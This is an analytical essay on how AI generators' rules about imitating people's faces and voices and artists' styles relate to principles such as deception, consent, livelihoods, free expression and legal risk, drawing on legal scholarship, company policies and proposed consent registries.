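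Provenance marks help with pictures that are already in circulation. OpenAI attaches metadata to its images using an industry standard called C2PA, and adds an invisible watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID. The watermark is a backup, since metadata can disappear when somebody takes a screenshot or saves the file in another format. If a fake photograph of the senator taking a bribe turns up online with an intact mark, investigators can trace it to a tool, and the developer can't easily blame a competitor.

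A missing mark proves very little, because the mark may have been lost or the generator may never have added one. OpenAI acknowledges that no single method solves the problem. A mark also doesn't show what the user asked for or whether the senator consented. A thousand marked fakes would prove that a product's safeguards had failed a thousand times, but nobody could calculate the failure rate without knowing how many requests the product had refused.

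## Do the rules follow from a principle?

A product can follow its developer's rules perfectly even if the rules are arbitrary. Developers seldom explain in full why they restrict imitation, but there are five reasons they could plausibly give:

- Preventing deception. People use recordings, pictures and signatures to find out who did what. An imitation that passes for the real thing misleads them, so developers shouldn't help anyone make one.
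- Respecting control over identity. People act in public through their faces and voices. Anyone who makes a face or voice do something new is acting in that person's place, which requires permission.
- Protecting artists' livelihoods. Artists live by selling work that only they can make. A generator that produces a close substitute, partly from what it learned from their work, takes income from them.
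- Protecting free expression. Art and politics have always involved borrowing and mockery. A ban stops harmless imitations along with harmful ones, so developers should allow imitation unless the harm is clear.
- Limiting legal risk. Lawsuits are expensive and the law is uncertain, so a company should refuse the requests most likely to get it sued.

Legal risk differs from the rest because it concerns what suits the company, whether or not the resulting rule is fair.

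### Defenders and critics

*What the Right of Publicity Can Learn from Trademark Law* (Dogan and Lemley, 2006) argues that the right of publicity had no clear theoretical foundation and had expanded to cover almost any profitable reference to a person. *Privacy, Property, and Publicity* (Lemley, 2019) suggests treating the right much like trademark law, as a protection against deception. That would limit the right, since most jokes and tributes mislead nobody. *Reframing Deepfakes* (Rothman, 2026) agrees that deception matters, but points out that a fake can humiliate people or take work away from them even when everyone knows it is fake.

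The philosopher Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, argues that making a deepfake without permission wrongs the person even if it does no harm. If someone you owe £50 steals your chequebook and forges a cheque for exactly that amount, they receive only what you owed them, but they still wrong you, because the payment was yours to make. In Kirkpatrick's view, labelling a fake performance doesn't make it acceptable, just as admitting to a forgery doesn't.

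The comparison is less convincing for labelled fakes. A cheque with "specimen" printed across it isn't a forgery, and a song marked "not Odile Farrant" is arguably more like that cheque than a forged one. Kirkpatrick would answer that even a labelled song uses Farrant's voice as raw material. People may disagree about whether that is wrong in itself, and Kirkpatrick concedes the same about sexual deepfakes that only their maker will ever see.

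Kirkpatrick allows some unauthorised pictures, such as cartoons, because a cartoonist interprets a face through their own skill, whereas a deepfake generates a new performance from the person's biometric data. This distinction puts satirists who can't draw at a disadvantage. A cartoonist could draw the senator asleep without permission, but a satirist would need permission to make a realistic version with an image generator.

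Lemley worries that a right to control one's identity has no obvious limit. If losing control counts as an injury, so does losing the fee you could have charged for permission, and then almost any use of your name injures you. Tushnet (2026), another law professor, adds that nobody creates a public identity alone, since telling your own life story also means telling part of your spouse's.

Performers' organisations tend to argue for control and income together. The Recording Academy supports the NO FAKES Act (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*). In November, Bryan Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, called for federal protection against unauthorised replicas (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). That protection would not help our painter of foggy harbours, because nobody is copying the painter's face or voice.

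In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues at Sony AI want artists to control their style as well, and point out that a signature style can take years to develop. *StyleGuard* (2025) notes that people can adapt an image generator to an artist's style with as few as 20 pictures. This makes the threat to artists more serious, but it also limits what one company can achieve by refusing to imitate a style.

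Rothman replies that actors already put up with losing jobs to reality television and animation, and will have to put up with losing some to computer-generated performers too. Unions can bargain for human actors, Rothman says, but the law shouldn't require productions to use them. Tushnet argues that if the aim is to serve people who prefer human-made work, telling them which work is human-made is enough. That helps Farrant, whose fans care who is singing, but does little for the painter when a hotel wants something grey for its lobby and doesn't care who made it.

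Among developers, Joanne Jang has given the clearest defence of free expression, writing in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that staff at AI companies shouldn't be the arbiters of what people may create. *Fun With GPT-4o Image Generation*, a commentary on the same launch, argued that two years of fairly good deepfake tools had done minimal harm. Grok's sexualised images have since made that argument hard to maintain. *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity* (Post and Rothman, 2020) argues that American publicity law is so unpredictable that it discourages lawful work. But Rothman thinks the free-speech defence is weakest when a fake deceives people or replaces a performer's own work.

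Companies rarely present legal risk as a principle, though OpenAI showed its concern about it by asking the US Copyright Office for a safe harbour. Tennessee's 2024 law gives them reason to worry because it covers software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness, if the distributor knows that person hasn't authorised it. A general music generator probably isn't covered, but an unauthorised "sing like Farrant" app would be.

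Even imitating style may be legally riskier than it looks. *Elements of Style* (Sobel, 2024) calls the slogan "You can't copyright style" meaningless at best and probably wrong, because some of what people call style is copyrightable and judges are inconsistent about when two images are too similar. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise blocking the painter's name. But rules based on legal risk favour people who can sue, and Hutiri and colleagues observe that individual artists often can't afford to.

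### Testing the reasons on six cases

The table shows whether each reason would lead a developer to the rule or result listed in the left-hand column. "Partly" means the reason supports only part of that rule or result.

| Rule or result | Deception | Control | Livelihoods | Expression | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a living artist's style but allow a studio's (OpenAI, March 2025) | No | Only if style is part of identity | Partly | Partly | No |
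| Require consent from the living but not for the dead (Sora at launch) | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Allow a labelled replica without consent (Google's impersonation clause) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Block a licensed likeness (reported of Google's video filter) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Treat a singer's name as loose inspiration (Lyria 3 in Gemini) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
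| Withhold a singer's voice even though it is part of her style (Lyria 3's aim) | Only if listeners are misled | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

None of the five reasons explains every row. The exception for studios is especially hard to explain by legal risk, because a studio owns films and characters and can afford lawyers, while an individual painter usually has less to sue over. The exception makes more sense as a compromise. Refusing to imitate a named artist's style helps protect that artist's livelihood, and allowing studio styles leaves room for fan art.

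The difference between the living and the dead is easier to defend, since a dead singer no longer acts or earns. But Rothman points out that living people may care how others will use their image after they die. California law also protects well-known people after death if their identities had commercial value when they died, and New York law protects dead performers. In December 2025, New York dropped its requirement that a replica of a dead person be likely to deceive the public, so a developer that relied on labels would now face more risk there.

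The blocked licence is the clearest case in which the rules don't follow from a principle. If the forum user's account is accurate, only the company's fear of liability or its inability to check the contract explains the refusal.

Farrant's breathy voice is the hardest case, because it is both part of her style and how people recognise her. Under Kirkpatrick's theory, a singer who naturally sounds like her does nothing wrong, but it is wrong to use software to generate a performance from her recordings. Ford's imitation of Bette Midler would also have been acceptable, because another woman sang it. The theory is less clear for a generator trained on millions of songs, because nobody can easily tell how much of one breathy ballad comes from Farrant.

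### Where the reasons combine and conflict

Deception and control work well together as tests. Rothman judges deepfakes of real people mainly by whether the person agreed and whether the public is misled. Randy Travis's openly AI-assisted song passes both tests, and a fake Farrant single fails both. The tests conflict when the singer agrees but the audience doesn't know. If Farrant licensed a clone and sold its songs as her own singing, she would keep control but her fans would be misled. Rothman notes that most right-of-publicity laws wouldn't help them.

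Rules against deception can also reduce what performers earn from licensing. In *Deepfakes and Private Rights in the Perspective of EU Law*, Benabou (2026) warns that protective measures could hold back the emerging market in synthetic performances. For example, Farrant's cloned songs might sell for less if they were labelled.

Performers who sign contracts can earn income from their work while losing control over how it is used. In *Laws v. Sony Music*, a singer objected to the reuse of her recording in a new song. The federal appeals court for the western states decided that the copyright owner could license the recording without asking her, and that federal copyright law overrode her publicity claim. Rothman fears that the NO FAKES Act could cause similar problems, because it would permit ten-year licences and let representatives approve replicas without consulting the person.

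The history of the right of publicity gives some support to that fear. In the 1953 case that lawyers usually treat as its origin, a chewing-gum company had exclusive contracts for baseball players' pictures, and a rival had signed the same players. Lemley summarises Rothman's earlier argument that companies, more than celebrities, wanted the stronger right, to stop a star from giving permission to two of them. A developer that accepted a record label's signature as Farrant's consent could likewise be mistaking the label's interests for Farrant's.

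### The case that the line is principled

Style and identity are different interests, even if some cases, like Farrant's voice, are hard. Painters need to borrow one another's techniques, so a ban on imitating style would restrict every other artist. A ban on replicas would restrict them little, because nobody else needs Farrant's actual voice to sing. A replica can also make it seem that someone did or said something they didn't, which a harbour scene in the painter's style doesn't do unless somebody adds the painter's signature.

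Blunt filters can be reasonable too, because developers have to act before they know what the user intends. Suppose a harmful fake does 20 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal. A developer should then block any type of request with more than a 1 in 21 (about 5%) chance of producing a harmful fake, even though most people making such requests are innocent. If an unwanted pastiche does only twice as much damage as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is 1 in 3. The same reasoning can support a strict filter for faces and a lenient one for styles.

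These numbers are invented, and a developer could choose others to justify almost any filter. The argument also implies that developers should reduce their uncertainty where this is easy. Checking a signed licence is much easier than guessing a stranger's intentions, so uncertainty is a poor reason for not giving users a clear way to submit a licence.

### The case that it isn't

OpenAI changed its rules for Sora repeatedly in the first three weeks, after complaints from studios, the families of famous performers and others with influence. After the complaint about Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI put families' control ahead of the free expression it had first defended. The free-speech argument was no weaker than before, so OpenAI seems to have given it less weight because of the complaint.

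The timing is good evidence that complaints caused some of the changes, but weaker evidence that the complainants' power caused them. Companies learn about failures from complaints, and Jang had written months earlier that changing policies in response to feedback was the point of releasing products gradually. Famous people are also likely to encounter failures first because more users try to depict them. Reporters are more likely to cover a film star's complaint than a wedding singer's, so the public record would look much the same even if OpenAI treated both fairly. In responding to Bryan Cranston's complaint, OpenAI was enforcing a rule it already had.

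Some changes went against powerful people's interests. In March 2025, OpenAI began letting users depict politicians and celebrities who hadn't opted out, and it kept allowing Studio Ghibli's style after images in that style became famous. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* points to competition from xAI and political pressure on AI companies to be "less woke". These explanations involve neither a principle about imitation nor giving in to celebrities.

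Grok is a stronger example of the influence of power. X announced its main restrictions on using Grok to undress people in images nine days after the British regulator contacted it, though such images were already wrong on any plausible moral view. The distinction between style and identity is defensible, but how quickly and strictly companies apply it seems to depend partly on who objects.

### Would other rules work better?

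A shared consent register could replace each company's own opt-out form. RSL Media, a nonprofit co-founded by the actor Cate Blanchett, launched in May 2026 with a standard that lets people declare whether AI systems may use their works, likeness or voice, according to Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026). Its Human Consent Registry followed in June. People can mark their identity as "allowed, allowed with terms, or prohibited", according to Computer Weekly's *Free utility tool stipulates how AI uses human name, image, likeness*.

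If Google used such a register, an artist could record a licence there, and the video filter could let the artist's partners through. The senator could also use the register to prohibit satire, unless developers made an exception for politics. Its definition of identity includes movement and other "signature or personal attributes", which could extend an actor's control from their face to their style of acting.

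A register also depends on developers consulting and obeying it. Hutiri and colleagues point to robots.txt, a file that sets out what automated programs may collect from a website. Many programs rarely check it, and some get round it by posing as programs with fewer restrictions.

Hutiri and colleagues propose checking consent each time a user asks for an output, with refusal as the default. Farrant could then allow the use of her voice in a classroom exercise and refuse it for an advertisement. This works well for voices, although users can lie about their purpose. It works less well for style, because people would need permission from a machine's operator to do something human painters do freely, and someone would have to decide who owns a style shared by a whole school of painters.

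Paying artists for the use of their style would address concerns about their livelihoods without a ban. The simplest scheme would charge a small fee whenever a prompt names a living artist, but users could avoid the fee by describing the style instead. A developer could also pay artists according to how much their work influenced each output, but Hutiri and colleagues note that tracing an output back to particular training examples is technically difficult.

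Someone would also have to decide which imitations require payment. *Learning Jazz Pianist Style with Cross-Attention Conditioning* (2026) describes a system for studying how individual pianists play, and compares it to the teaching pieces Dick Hyman wrote in other pianists' styles. Charging a student for such imitations seems wrong if Hyman's readers could learn the same way for free. Charging a company that fills a streaming service with imitations is much easier to justify. But money wouldn't satisfy someone like Tom Waits, who objected to musicians doing commercials at all.

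The last option is to ban realistic imitations of people only when they are likely to mislead. This would treat the living and the dead alike, allow licensed replicas with clear labels, and leave imitation of style unrestricted. It would be easier to write into American law than a broader ban. Sobel (2026), in *A Real Account of Deep Fakes*, expects anti-deepfake laws to force courts to decide how far a statute may ban expression simply because it is outrageous. But the First Amendment doesn't stop a private company from setting stricter rules for its own product.

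A developer that adopted this rule would need at least two others. One would ban sexual images made without consent, whether or not they are labelled. The other would require consent for replicas that could replace a performer's own work. Under these rules, a satirist could publish a clearly labelled recording of the senator, but a stranger couldn't release a labelled song in Farrant's voice, because people might listen to it instead of paying for hers.
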